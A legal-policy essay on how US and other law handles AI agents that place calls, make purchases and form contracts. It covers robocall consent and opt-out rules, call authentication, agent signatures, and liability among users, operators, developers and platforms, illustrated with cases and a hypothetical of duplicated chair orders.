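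Trading law also treats a licensed firm as the operator and holds it responsible for software it has bought. Dana is not a firm and has no way to test her agent, so a company that offers agents to the public could take on the firm's role. Small companies could have lighter duties, much as RTS 6 adjusts several of its requirements to the nature, scale and complexity of a business. Who should pay when something goes wrong is a separate question.

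If Dana runs a free agent on her own laptop, no such company exists. Private investors who trade with their own agents pose the same problem, and the market access rule deals with it by making their broker check the orders. ESMA's briefing may do something similar by treating a firm that executes orders from someone else's algorithm as engaged in algorithmic trading itself. The law firm CMS says in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that it is unclear how this would work in practice.

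When an AI agent makes a purchase, the closest equivalent to a broker is the company that issues the payment card. A spending limit on a single-use card number, like those Muse uses, applies regardless of what the agent decides or who wrote its software.

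## Consent, caller identification and the right to refuse calls

A spending limit protects Dana from her agent, but it doesn't protect the people the agent contacts. US robocall law protects the people being called by requiring callers to get their permission, identify themselves and stop when told to. People can also refuse most sales calls in advance by joining a national do-not-call list, and phone companies sign calls digitally to make it harder for scammers to fake a number.

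### Two kinds of consent

The consent a caller needs to use an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice depends on the purpose of the call. A dentist's reminder to a mobile phone needs "prior express consent", which a patient can give aloud or by writing her number on a form. A sales call needs "prior express written consent", the highest level of consent, as Scott, Conley and Apacible-Bernardo explain in *How the FCC and FTC regulate AI-powered robocalls*. Under the FCC's rules, this means a signed agreement that identifies the seller and the phone number and makes clear that the person is accepting automated sales calls. A ticked box on a website can count as a signature. The seller can't make consent a condition of buying something.

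The statute requires only "prior express consent". A 2012 FCC rule added the requirement that consent be in writing, and since *McLaughlin* a trial judge can decide independently whether the statute supports that requirement.

The FCC has already tried and failed once to tighten the consent rules. Someone comparing car insurance prices online might tick one box and agree to calls from hundreds of "marketing partners" listed behind a link. In December 2023 the FCC adopted a rule requiring people to consent to one seller at a time and the calls to relate to the subject of the website. In January 2025, three days before the rule was due to take effect, the Eleventh Circuit struck it down in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC*. The court reasoned that "prior express consent" has its ordinary meaning, and that a person can clearly agree to hear from several companies about several subjects.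 That is a fair reading of the words, but it means one tick can still authorize a great many calls.

A message in an artificial or prerecorded voice must name whoever is responsible for the call and give a callback number. Telemarketers must transmit accurate caller ID and may call only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the called person's time zone. When Dana's agent phones a restaurant, the responsible party could be Dana or the company that runs the agent, so naming both would be sensible.

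### The Do Not Call Registry

The National Do Not Call Registry applies to sales calls even when a person dials by hand and speaks live. It opened in 2003 and had 259 million active registrations by 30 September 2025, according to the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book*. Telemarketers must download the registry and check their call lists against it before calling. They renew their access every year and pay a fee if they need more than five area codes, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Announces Increased Telemarketer Fees to Access the National Do Not Call* (2026).

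A company may still call a number on the National Do Not Call Registry if the person who registered it has given written permission, bought something from the company in the past 18 months, or made an inquiry in the past three months. That person can end the exception by telling the company to stop calling. Political calls, surveys and charities' own calls fall outside the Registry because it covers only sales calls.

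Sales robocalls need written permission whether or not the number is on the Do Not Call Registry, so the Registry matters most for calls and texts that the robocall rules don't cover. The furniture chain's 10,000 texts probably fall outside the autodialer definition. They could still break the Do Not Call rules if they went to registered customers whose last purchase was three years ago, although the Seventh Circuit doesn't count texts as calls in private Do Not Call suits.

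The National Do Not Call Registry covers calls based on their purpose, so it already applies to AI agents that make sales calls. It doesn't help a restaurant owner who is tired of agents calling to ask about tables, because those calls aren't sales calls and the Registry is meant for personal numbers.

### The October 2026 opt-out order

In 2015 the FCC ruled that people could withdraw consent in any reasonable way and callers couldn't insist on their own method. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Bolster Consumers Consent Rights Under TCPA* describes a later proposal to write this into the rules and make callers stop within 24 hours. The rule the FCC adopted in 2024 allowed ten business days. Under its "revoke all" provision, replying STOP to one message would end all robocalls from that caller that needed consent. The FCC has repeatedly postponed that provision, most recently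 to 31 January 2027.

The FCC changed its position on both points in an order, FCC 26-67, that it released on 1 October 2026 and that took effect on 25 November. A caller may now treat a STOP sent in reply to an informational message as covering only that category, so a patient who stops payment reminders can still get appointment reminders. A STOP sent in reply to an advertisement still ends all advertising robocalls from that caller.

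A caller may also designate an exclusive way to opt out. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* lists the three permitted methods:

- a voice or keypress option during the call
- a reply to a text using a standard word such as "stop" or "quit"
- a website or phone number that the caller provides.

A caller that designates a method for opt-out requests must disclose it clearly on the call or in the text, and can then ignore requests made in any other way. If the caller designates no method, it must honor any reasonable request.

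The change had unusually broad support. The FCC's September draft order cited support from banks, utilities and the National Consumer Law Center, which accepted an exclusive method if it was easy, automated and clearly disclosed. Companies complained that staff had to sort oddly worded opt-out requests by hand. One energy group alleged that some people ignored the simple instructions and used vague phrases that software would miss, so that they could sue. Bankers cited a survey in which 62% of respondents worried that "revoke all" would cut off messages such as fraud alerts.

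The case against the change is that a caller may now keep calling someone who has clearly said "stop calling me". If the caller accepts opt-outs only through a website, somebody who answers while driving has to remember the address. A company that sorts its messages into eight categories can require a separate opt-out for each. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), opposing looser opt-out rules the previous autumn, argued that opting out is one of the few ways people can stop calls without a lawsuit or the government's help. The FCC put off deciding whether callers must offer one way to stop all their calls and messages, and is accepting reply comments on that question until 28 December.

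The cost argument is weakest for AI callers, because a conversational agent, unlike a recording, can understand a request such as "please don't ring again, my husband has died". The order still lets operators of both ignore such requests. This gap mostly concerns informational calls, since sales calls in an artificial voice must still offer an automated opt-out during the call. A legislature writing rules for agents could close the gap by requiring any agent that can hold a conversation to honor a refusal made in that conversation.

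### How phone companies sign a call

Consent rules do little against a caller nobody can identify. In 2019 Congress ordered phone companies to adopt a system for authenticating caller ID, known by the acronym STIR/SHAKEN, and the largest had to have it running by 30 June 2021. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals released in May, describes how it works:

1. The caller's phone company, called the originating provider, decides how much it knows about the customer and the number.
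2. It creates a small digital record containing the calling number, its own name and a grade of A, B or C, and signs the record with a secret key. An approved authority has issued it a certificate confirming whose key it is.
3. The signed record travels with the call through any companies in between.
4. The company that delivers the call uses a matching public key to check the signature. It can then use the grade to help decide whether to connect the call, block it or label it as likely spam.

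| Grade | Does the signing company know the customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No, as with many calls arriving from abroad | No |

The attestation grade doesn't show whether a call is honest. A scammer who rents a number under his real name can properly get an A, while an honest dentist may get a B because she got her number from a different phone company than the one signing her calls. The signature also doesn't indicate whether an AI will speak on the call.

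The main weakness is that phone companies grade the calls of their own paying customers. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls because its customer had vouched that it had the right to use the numbers. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carried an A. The American Bankers Association found that more than half of 12,900 calls faking the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers had an A or a B. The industry body that oversees the certificates can expel companies that grade dishonestly, but the only ones it has permanently removed on its own initiative had failed to pay fees or file revenue data. Some others corrected their practices after complaints.

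The system also works only on internet-based phone networks, so a call that crosses older equipment can lose its signature. The Congressional Research Service estimates that about 45% of calls are fully signed. Text messages have no equivalent system.

### Knowing the customer

A phone company's signature on a call is only as reliable as its knowledge of the caller, so the FCC spent much of 2026 considering what companies must find out. The existing rule requires them to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep illegal callers off the network but doesn't specify any. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, FCC chairman Carr (2026) wrote that some companies "do the bare minimum (or worse)".

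The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), adopted on 30 April, borrows from the identity checks that banks run on new customers. It suggests requiring a name, physical address, government identification number and second phone number from each new or renewing customer. High-volume callers would also have to state the purpose of their calls. Phone companies would check the documents and keep them for four years after the customer left. The FCC also proposed a base penalty of $2,500 for each illegal call. At that rate, the penalty for the 3,978 fake Biden calls would be about $9.9 million, compared with the $1 million that Lingo paid.

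Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reports that phone companies urged caution. The FCC also asked about the burden on small companies and the privacy risk of storing so much personal data. People who buy prepaid phones have the most to lose, because some have good reasons not to give a name and address.

In May the FCC also proposed allowing an A only when the signing company assigned the number itself, or when the customer can show a certificate from the company that did. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule by early December. On 19 November the FCC did vote to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

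Proposals that require phone companies to know their customers would fit AI agents poorly. A company whose agent phones restaurants for a million users may hold one account, so the phone company can know who holds the account without knowing which user is behind a particular call. The FCC is already concerned about this gap with resellers, which buy phone service in bulk and sell it on. A record-keeping duty like the one in trading law would narrow the gap for agents, because the operator would have to know its users.

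### Did the measures work?

The FTC received about 5 million reports of unwanted calls in fiscal year 2021. Reports fell in each of the next three years, to 2,085,133 in 2024, then rose by about a quarter to more than 2.6 million in 2025, still some 48% below 2021.

The number of robocalls hardly changed. Americans received 4.2 billion in April 2026, or about 13 each, according to YouMail, a call-blocking company whose figures the Congressional Research Service uses. YouMail's total for 2021 was about 50 billion, which is also roughly 4.2 billion a month. These estimates include legal calls, such as school closure notices and pharmacy reminders, so illegal calls may have fallen while legal ones increased. Phones may also have blocked or labeled more calls before anyone answered, or people may have stopped bothering to complain.

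Complaints seem to reflect actual changes in unwanted calling. TransNexus' *FTC releases Do Not Call Registry Data Book for FY2025* notes that they jumped in July 2025, when YouMail also recorded a jump in scam calls. But callers also changed methods. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. Texts were the most common way for impostor scammers to reach people in 2025, when reported losses to impostor scams passed $3.5 billion.

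Fines have been the least convincing part of robocall enforcement. In 2023 the government collected none of the robocall penalties that the FCC imposed that year. The FCC can't sue to collect, so it has to refer cases to the Justice Department, which pursued collection in two of the nine cases referred between January 2018 and November 2023. In 2024 the department won a $9.9 million penalty against an Idaho man and a $10 million penalty against a company that couldn't pay it. The FCC can also cut off phone companies, which doesn't depend on collecting money. In August 2025 it removed nearly 1,400 of them from a database in which they must register before other companies may carry their calls.

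The effect of each measure is uncertain. The FTC presented the fall in complaints alongside its own enforcement, including a large crackdown in 2023, but complaints had started falling before that. The 2021 deadline for signing calls fits the timing better, and the Congressional Research Service reports that observers credit signing with an 11% drop in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022. But call-blocking apps and the move to texts came in the same years. Small phone companies had later deadlines than large ones, so if signing works, illegal calls should have dropped first on the large networks. Even that comparison could mislead, because scammers whose calls started failing could move to a smaller company.

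### Signed identity for agents on the web

Amazon's complaint about Comet and Muse was partly that it couldn't tell them from human shoppers. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, have been working on a remedy called Web Bot Auth. An agent's operator publishes a public key on its website, the agent signs each request it sends to an online shop, and the shop checks the signature. ChatGPT Agent signed its requests much this way when it launched in 2025.

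This resembles call signing, except that nobody vouches for the operator. A phone company signs for its customers, and other companies can refuse its calls if it does so badly, whereas a web agent's operator signs for itself and anyone can publish a key. The signature proves that two visits came from the same operator, so a shop can build up a record of which operators behave well, but it doesn't prove that the operator is honest or that Dana approved the purchase.

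The method also works better for agents that run on the operator's own servers, where the operator can keep its key secret. If the agent runs in a browser on Dana's laptop, as Comet does, anyone with a copy of the software might extract the key and sign as that operator. The operator could sign each request from its servers instead, but it would then learn more about what Dana does online.

Experience with phone calls suggests that operators should not rate themselves. A useful signature for agents might separate what the operator can prove, such as that the software is its own, from what it only claims, such as that a customer approved an order. Shops would also need somewhere to report false claims, and a body that acts on the reports.

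### One refusal for every agent

A website can post a file called robots.txt listing the pages that automated visitors shouldn't open. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal standard in 2022, but compliance is voluntary and the file doesn't block access. It was designed for crawlers, and Google has told site owners that its tools generally ignore the file when they fetch a page at a user's request. An AI agent's maker can argue that nearly everything its agent does is also at a user's request.

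Two web privacy signals show how much compliance depends on a legal duty. From about 2011, web browsers could send sites a "Do Not Track" request. No US law required sites to obey it, most ignored it, and the group writing the standard disbanded in 2019. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, asks sites not to sell the visitor's data. California requires businesses to honor it, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that accused it, in part, of ignoring the signal.

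A national registry of people who refuse contact from AI agents would face problems the FTC identified in June 2004, when it advised Congress against a Do Not Email list. Spammers could have used the list as a directory of working addresses, and nobody could reliably trace who had sent an email. The FTC wanted senders authenticated first, which suggests that agents should have working signatures to identify them before a registry is built. The registry could also answer queries about one address at a time without releasing the whole list, as the FCC's Reassigned Numbers Database does for callers checking whether a phone number has changed hands.

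A registry for refusing calls from AI agents would also need to distinguish between purposes. Someone may want no calls from sales agents but still want to hear from a friend who can't speak and uses an agent to make calls. A list that refused all agents would block the friend too. The Do Not Call Registry handles this reasonably well by covering only sales calls.

### When one agent contacts another

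Suppose the furniture chain's agent calls Dana's mobile in a synthetic voice, and an assistant on her phone answers. The TCPA requires the prior express consent of the "called party", which means Dana, since the law doesn't treat her assistant as a person. The assistant can't authorize that call by saying "go ahead", because consent must come before the call. It might be able to agree to the next call if Dana had given it that power, but the FCC's rule for sales calls requires the signature of the person called, and it is unclear whether her software could supply it.

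The more common case will probably involve a form. Dana asks her agent for quotes on a sofa, and the agent fills in a comparison site's form, ticking every box to reach the next page. One box accepts automated sales calls from forty companies. Since the Eleventh Circuit's decision, a single tick can cover all forty, and only software has read the disclosure meant to warn her. A court might well find that Dana never consented, but by then she would have been getting calls for weeks. An agent should leave such boxes empty unless its user has asked for the calls, and should get the user's approval before ticking a required one. If the agent signs its requests, the site has notice that probably no person read the disclosure, which makes it harder for the companies to rely on the tick.

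Agents could make it easier to refuse calls. Dana's assistant can find a caller's designated opt-out website and fill in the form once for each of eight categories, which removes much of the burden that the October order puts on her. People without an assistant would still have to do it themselves.

If one AI agent places a call and another answers it, the call may never interrupt anyone. The TCPA would still apply, because making the call is the violation. But Congress was protecting people from interruption, and a person would lose little if her assistant turned away thirty sales calls while she slept. She might lose more if it told a caller that she was away until Sunday, or how much she could spend. Consent to receive a call doesn't cover what information her assistant may disclose after answering.

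## Who is liable for an automated call, purchase or contract

If Dana's assistant tells a salesman how much she can spend, or her agent ticks a box that brings her forty sales calls, she can't sue the software, which isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. She would have to sue a person or company instead, such as the developer that made the AI model, the operator that runs the agent, or the platform it acted on. Anyone the agent harmed while acting for her could also seek damages from Dana.

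### Who makes a call

The TCPA puts its duties on whoever "makes" or "initiates" a call but defines neither word. In 2013 the FCC ruled that a person initiates a call by taking the steps needed to physically place it. In a 2015 order, the FCC confirmed that the initiator can also be someone "so involved in the placing of a specific telephone call" that the law should treat them as having initiated it, and applied the test to three phone apps.

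| App | What it sent | What the user decided | Who made the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouMail | A text replying to someone who had left the user a voicemail | Whether to reply, to which callers, and most of the wording | The user |
| TextMe | An invitation to join the app | Whether, when and to whom to send it, but not the wording | The user |
| Glide, in one scenario | An invitation to everyone in the user's contact list | Little or nothing | The app company |

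The FCC gave more weight to who chose the recipients than to who wrote the message. TextMe wrote the invitations, which troubled the Commission, but each user had to tap an invite button, choose which friends to invite and press send. The FCC added that a platform's liability can also depend on whether it knowingly let clients use its service for unlawful calls.

If Dana tells her agent to phone a particular restaurant at noon, she has made the choices that TextMe's users made, so she is probably the caller even though she wrote none of the words. If she asks for "somewhere nice" and the agent phones twenty restaurants, she chose to have calls made, but not how many or to whom. If an agent starts phoning people without a request, its operator is in a position close to Glide's. The operator may be liable even when Dana picks the restaurant and the time, because its computers usually do the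 dialing. Since *McLaughlin*, judges can also depart from the FCC's test.

Voters and the League of Women Voters used the test against two companies that had helped deliver the fake Biden calls, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation. In March 2025 a federal judge in New Hampshire assumed that neither had physically placed the calls but still refused to dismiss the case, according to the National Law Review's *New Hampshire Deepfake Scandal TCPA Lawsuit* (2025). Voice Broadcasting had allegedly helped refine the message and suggested a false opt-out, which gave voters the personal phone number of a well-known Democrat. The judge reasoned that the companies' liability would depend on what they knew and how much they took part. The League of Women Voters reports that both companies and Lingo Telecom later settled and that the court entered judgment against Steve Kramer, so no trial tested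 the allegations.

### Sellers and their telemarketers

Many companies hire telemarketers to make their sales calls. The FCC's 2013 ruling arose from suits against DISH Network, a satellite television company that did this. *Brief for Federal Communications Commission* (2013), which defended the ruling in court, explains that a seller doesn't initiate its telemarketer's calls but can be vicariously liable for them, meaning legally responsible for someone else's wrongdoing.

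Ordinary agency law decides when a seller is liable for a telemarketer's calls. A seller is liable if it authorized the telemarketer to act for it and controlled the work. It can also be liable if its own conduct led the person called to believe that the telemarketer had its authority, for instance because it let the telemarketer use its brand. A seller that learns of illegal calls and knowingly keeps the business they bring in may have ratified them.

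The FCC refused to extend seller liability to every call made "simply to aid or benefit the seller", according to Arent Fox's *FCC Issues Declaratory Ruling on Actions of Third-Party Telemarketers*. Commissioner Ajit Pai dissented in part. The act lets people sue over repeated Do Not Call violations "by or on behalf of" one company, and Pai read "on behalf of" to include telemarketers the seller didn't control, according to Inside Privacy's *FCC Confirms That Sellers Can Be Liable for Telemarketer TCPA Violations*. Pai's reading would make it harder for a seller to stay ignorant of how its leads are found.

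A seller that runs its own AI agent can't blame an outside telemarketer for the agent's calls. Liability is harder to assign when a chain of companies is involved. *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls* (Levine, 2026) describes one such lawsuit, *Baus v. Allstate*. A man in Washington State says that a voice calling itself "Lisa with Consumer Insurance Association" offered to save him up to $450 on car insurance, and that a local Allstate agency phoned him the same day. He says he told the agency that the first call had come from an AI and asked it not to call again, but got three more calls. He is suing the agency, its lead vendor and Allstate. The vendor admits calling him but denies that the voice was artificial.

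The agency's callback connects it to the first call, and the calls after his complaint would help him argue ratification. Allstate is less directly connected to the calls, so he will need evidence that it controlled the agency's marketing or knowingly accepted the results. A suit over prerecorded Medicare calls from "Ashley, your health center representative" failed at this stage because the plaintiff hadn't plausibly connected the calls to the defendant, according to *TCPA Tracker April June 2025* (2025).

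The plaintiff suing Mortgage One Funding, a Michigan lender, alleges that either the lender or telemarketers working for it made the artificial-voice calls, according to Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026). Retell AI, which sells AI callers, cites the case in *The 2026 TCPA Compliance Playbook for Voice AI Outbound* (2026) to support the view that the business behind the calls is liable "regardless of which downstream vendor pressed dial". This view is convenient for a vendor and overstates the FCC's rule, which requires an agency relationship. The vendor can also be liable if it placed the calls.

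### Suits against the makers of AI tools

*Lowry v. OpenAI* seeks to extend liability from the seller to the AI developer. A Virginia consumer sued OpenAI and the messaging platform Twilio over marketing texts from a firm called Fresh Start Group. The proposed class includes everyone on the Do Not Call Registry who received a marketing message generated on an OpenAI platform without consenting to it. *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls/Texts* (National Law Review, 2025), written by a law firm that defends such cases, puts the theoretical exposure at over $1 trillion, based on a guess about how many illegal messages use OpenAI's models. It also calls the class far too broad.

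The claim against OpenAI looks weak under the FCC's test. OpenAI didn't choose who got the texts, and the FCC didn't treat TextMe as the caller just because it wrote the words of a text. The claim would be stronger with evidence that OpenAI knew a customer was texting people illegally and did nothing. There appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026.

The makers of AI tools that answer phones face wiretapping claims instead. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, in which a woman phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached SoundHound's voice agent. She alleges that the company transcribed the call, took her card number and kept the information to improve its AI. California law requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call. SoundHound's natural defense is that it was only an extension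 of the restaurant. The plaintiff answers by quoting SoundHound's privacy policy, in which the company says it uses conversations to improve its services.

A similar argument has already worked against Invoca, which analyzed AT&T's customer calls. In November 2025, a California judge found it plausible that Invoca was a third party using the calls for its own purposes rather than merely AT&T's agent, according to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025). Two months later, an Illinois court dismissed a federal claim over a dental company's AI phone service. The court treated the call analysis as part of the phone service, and the use of call data to refine the AI as at least incidental to that service, according to Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026).

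These rulings are about privacy, but the Invoca reasoning could matter to any operator. If an operator's shopping agent steers users towards products on which the operator earns a commission, the operator will find it harder to argue that it only did what its customer wanted.

### What phone companies owe

A phone company that merely carries a call doesn't count as making it under the TCPA. Under a standard the FCC set for faxes in 1992, which courts have since applied to calls and texts, a carrier is liable only if it is highly involved or if it knows of the illegal use and doesn't act. Separate FCC rules require phone companies to help trace a suspicious call within 24 hours of a request and to stop illegal traffic after the FCC warns them. If a company ignores the warning, the FCC can order other phone companies to block its calls.

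The FTC's telemarketing rule forbids anyone, not just phone companies, to give "substantial assistance" to a telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking the main parts of the rule. An AI developer could meet a duty like this more easily than it could bear liability for every call, because it wouldn't have to read each customer's conversations. It still couldn't ignore credible complaints.

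### Five hundred dollars a call

The TCPA lets the person called sue for $500 per violation, or for the actual loss if that is greater. A judge may triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. The person called doesn't have to prove any financial loss, and the act sets no overall limit. If the furniture chain has an AI voice phone 10,000 past customers on their mobiles without consent, one call each, the exposure is:

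- 10,000 × $500 = $5 million in ordinary damages
- 10,000 × $1,500 = $15 million if the judge triples them in full.

Few people would hire a lawyer over a single call, but a class action can combine thousands of claims. Class actions also don't depend on the government, which has collected few of its robocall fines. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, a jury found in 2017 that one of DISH's dealers had made more than 51,000 calls to people on the Do Not Call Registry. The jury awarded $400 a call, and the judge tripled the total to about $61 million because DISH had known of the dealer's violations and done little about them. An appeals court upheld the award in 2019. The risk of such an award gives sellers good reason to check who is calling for them. Without a class, the risk is much smaller. The fake Biden calls reached nearly 10,000 voters, but the final judgment against Kramer awarded damages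 to three.

Critics answer that the money is out of proportion to the harm and that lawyers sue companies that can pay, while overseas scammers never appear in court. Dissenting from the FCC's 2015 order, Pai predicted that trial lawyers would benefit most from a broader TCPA. In March 2026 a Nevada judge certified a class action against a single realtor over prerecorded messages, which Maatman, Riley and Garippo value at $3 million in *Nevada Federal Court Certifies A $3 Million Dollar TCPA Class Action*. Steptoe's *Court Recommends That a TCPA Defendant Consider Filing a Rule 11 Motion* says that most defendants settle before they can present evidence, because a loss could bankrupt them. The firm represents defendants, but its example is fair. A man claimed he had replied to marketing texts with a stop instruction, the company produced a record of what he had actually sent, and the judge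 suggested that the company consider asking for sanctions.

Courts can also limit total damages. A jury verdict against the marketing company ViSalus came to $925 million for about 1.85 million prerecorded calls, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether that amount was unconstitutionally large.

Both sides have a point, since $500 a call is a serious threat to a solvent company but barely affects a scammer abroad. It could also be a heavy penalty for individuals whose agents make calls. If Dana's agent calls twenty restaurant owners on their mobiles without their consent, the minimum is $10,000, because the act has no lower rate for individuals. The Do Not Call provisions are more lenient, since they allow a suit only after more than one call within a year, usually cap damages at $500 a call, and give a defense to callers with reasonable procedures for avoiding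 violations.

### Contracts that software makes

Contract law already addresses automation. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some form, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or read the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract likewise isn't invalid just because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

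The official comments to UETA call an electronic agent a tool and hold its user responsible for the result. They assume programs that follow fixed instructions, but they recognize that software might one day act autonomously and leave it to courts to adapt the definition.

UETA, unlike E-SIGN, also has a rule on errors. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can escape the contract if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. For example, someone who orders 11 lamps instead of 1 by typing error and never sees a confirmation page can send back the extra ten. The rule covers a person's mistake, so a mistake by the buyer's own software probably falls under the general law of mistake, which usually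 lets the buyer escape only if the seller knew or should have known about the error, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, has a rule that suits AI agents better, though it has no force until a country enacts it. The parties can agree on whose actions an automated system's actions are treated as. Otherwise, they are treated as the actions of the person who uses the system for that purpose. But if the other party knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected an action, it can't rely on that action.

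When programs act for both sides of a deal, it isn't obvious what the seller knew. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange caused B2C2's program to sell at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer who had set that price as a fallback, found that he hadn't expected to profit from anyone's mistake, and held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. A dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought any honest trader who saw the prices would have realized at once that something was wrong. Mance's approach suits AI agents better, because the majority's depends on a person having fixed the program's behavior in advance.

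### Blaming the software

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. When he asked for a refund, Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason for Moffatt to check one page of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$800. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers cite it widely because so few companies have made the argument openly.

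Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or shares the fault with someone else.

Operators are therefore likely to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) answer in *Law at the Speed of AI* that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Companies have published enough incidents of agents exceeding their instructions that a new one shouldn't surprise anybody. This argument is persuasive when an agent spends too much, but less so when it causes a kind of harm nobody has seen before.

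### Does the law need to treat software as an agent?

When someone hires a human assistant, the common law of agency governs what the assistant may do, what the assistant owes the employer, and when the assistant's promises bind the employer. Kolt uses this law and the economics of delegation to identify problems with AI agents. A user knows little about an agent's abilities before using it and may struggle to check its work afterwards. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that they will work on software, which doesn't respond to commissions or the threat of a lawsuit and makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

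One reply is that the law can find someone responsible despite these difficulties. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law, says that a computer program can't be a legal agent and is an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI programs are "risky agents without intentions", and that the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards such as reasonable care. On this view, the law only needs rules that attribute the software's acts to somebody. Courts can still treat the software's supplier as a legal agent. In 2024, for example, a California judge allowed a claim that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its AI hiring tools.

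The reply works well for outsiders, because a shop that sells to Dana's software knows whom to bill and doesn't have to ask what the software was allowed to do. It works less well for Dana. If a human assistant ignored her instructions, the shop might still hold her to the purchase, but she could recover her loss from him, because agents owe duties to the people they act for. A program has no such duties and can't pay her. Dana has to pay for a purchase attributed to her, and whether she can recover the money from the operator depends on their contract. Kolt's concerns are strongest here. A legislature could address them by imposing a human agent's duties of care, obedience and loyalty on operators, without treating the software as a person.

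### Forty chairs

Suppose Dana asks her agent to buy four dining chairs at $90 each. The shop's page freezes after payment, so the agent retries nine times, and the page freezes each time. All ten orders go through, and Dana now owns forty chairs and has paid $3,600 instead of $360.

Dana is the buyer as far as the shop is concerned, because UETA treats the agent as her tool. She could argue that if the agent's orders count as hers, so do its errors, which would let her use the error rule, but a court may well say that the rule protects only people. Her better argument is that the shop should have realized something was wrong when it received ten identical orders within a few minutes. Federal law limits her liability for unauthorized use of her credit card to $50, but that limit may not apply because she gave the agent the card.

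**The operator** is the best target for Dana's own claim. It could have stopped the agent after the second attempt, as the trading rules require of a repeating algorithm. In California, it can't argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that the shop's page caused the error, or point to terms of service in which Dana accepted the risk. Consumer law may override those terms, but courts have hardly begun to test them in cases involving agents.

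**The developer** of the underlying model has probably never dealt with Dana. US courts generally don't let a buyer sue a manufacturer in tort when a faulty product has cost her only money. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. But it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover the chairs. The operator might recover something from the developer under their contract if the model caused the mistake.

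**The shop**, which is the platform in this case, ran the page that froze, and a simple check for duplicate orders would have prevented most of the loss. If it had banned agents from its site, as Amazon did with Comet, it might argue that Dana broke its terms, but that would be a strange reason to make her keep the chairs.

Dana would most likely return 36 chairs and argue about the shipping, which might cost a few hundred dollars. No statute gives her $500 for each mistaken order, so she is unlikely to find a lawyer, and the outcome will depend on the shop's refund policy or on whether her card company reverses the charge.

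## Definitions based on human involvement and definitions written for AI agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law on electronic contracts, defines an electronic agent partly by the absence of human review. Several other laws also use human involvement to decide whether conduct is automated. This kind of test doesn't have to describe the technology, so it can still apply when the technology changes. But it has to specify how much human involvement is enough for conduct not to count as automated, and the operator of an AI agent can choose almost any amount.

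### California's bot law

In 2018 California's legislature passed a law against deceptive bots. Under the law, an automated online account is a bot if "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are "not the result of a person" (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). Because the definition covers both actions and posts, an account that only follows people or only writes reviews can be a bot.

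The ban is narrower than the definition. As reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*, the law prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity. The purpose must also be to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. An agent that silently buys sofas doesn't mislead anyone about what it is, so the ban doesn't cover it.

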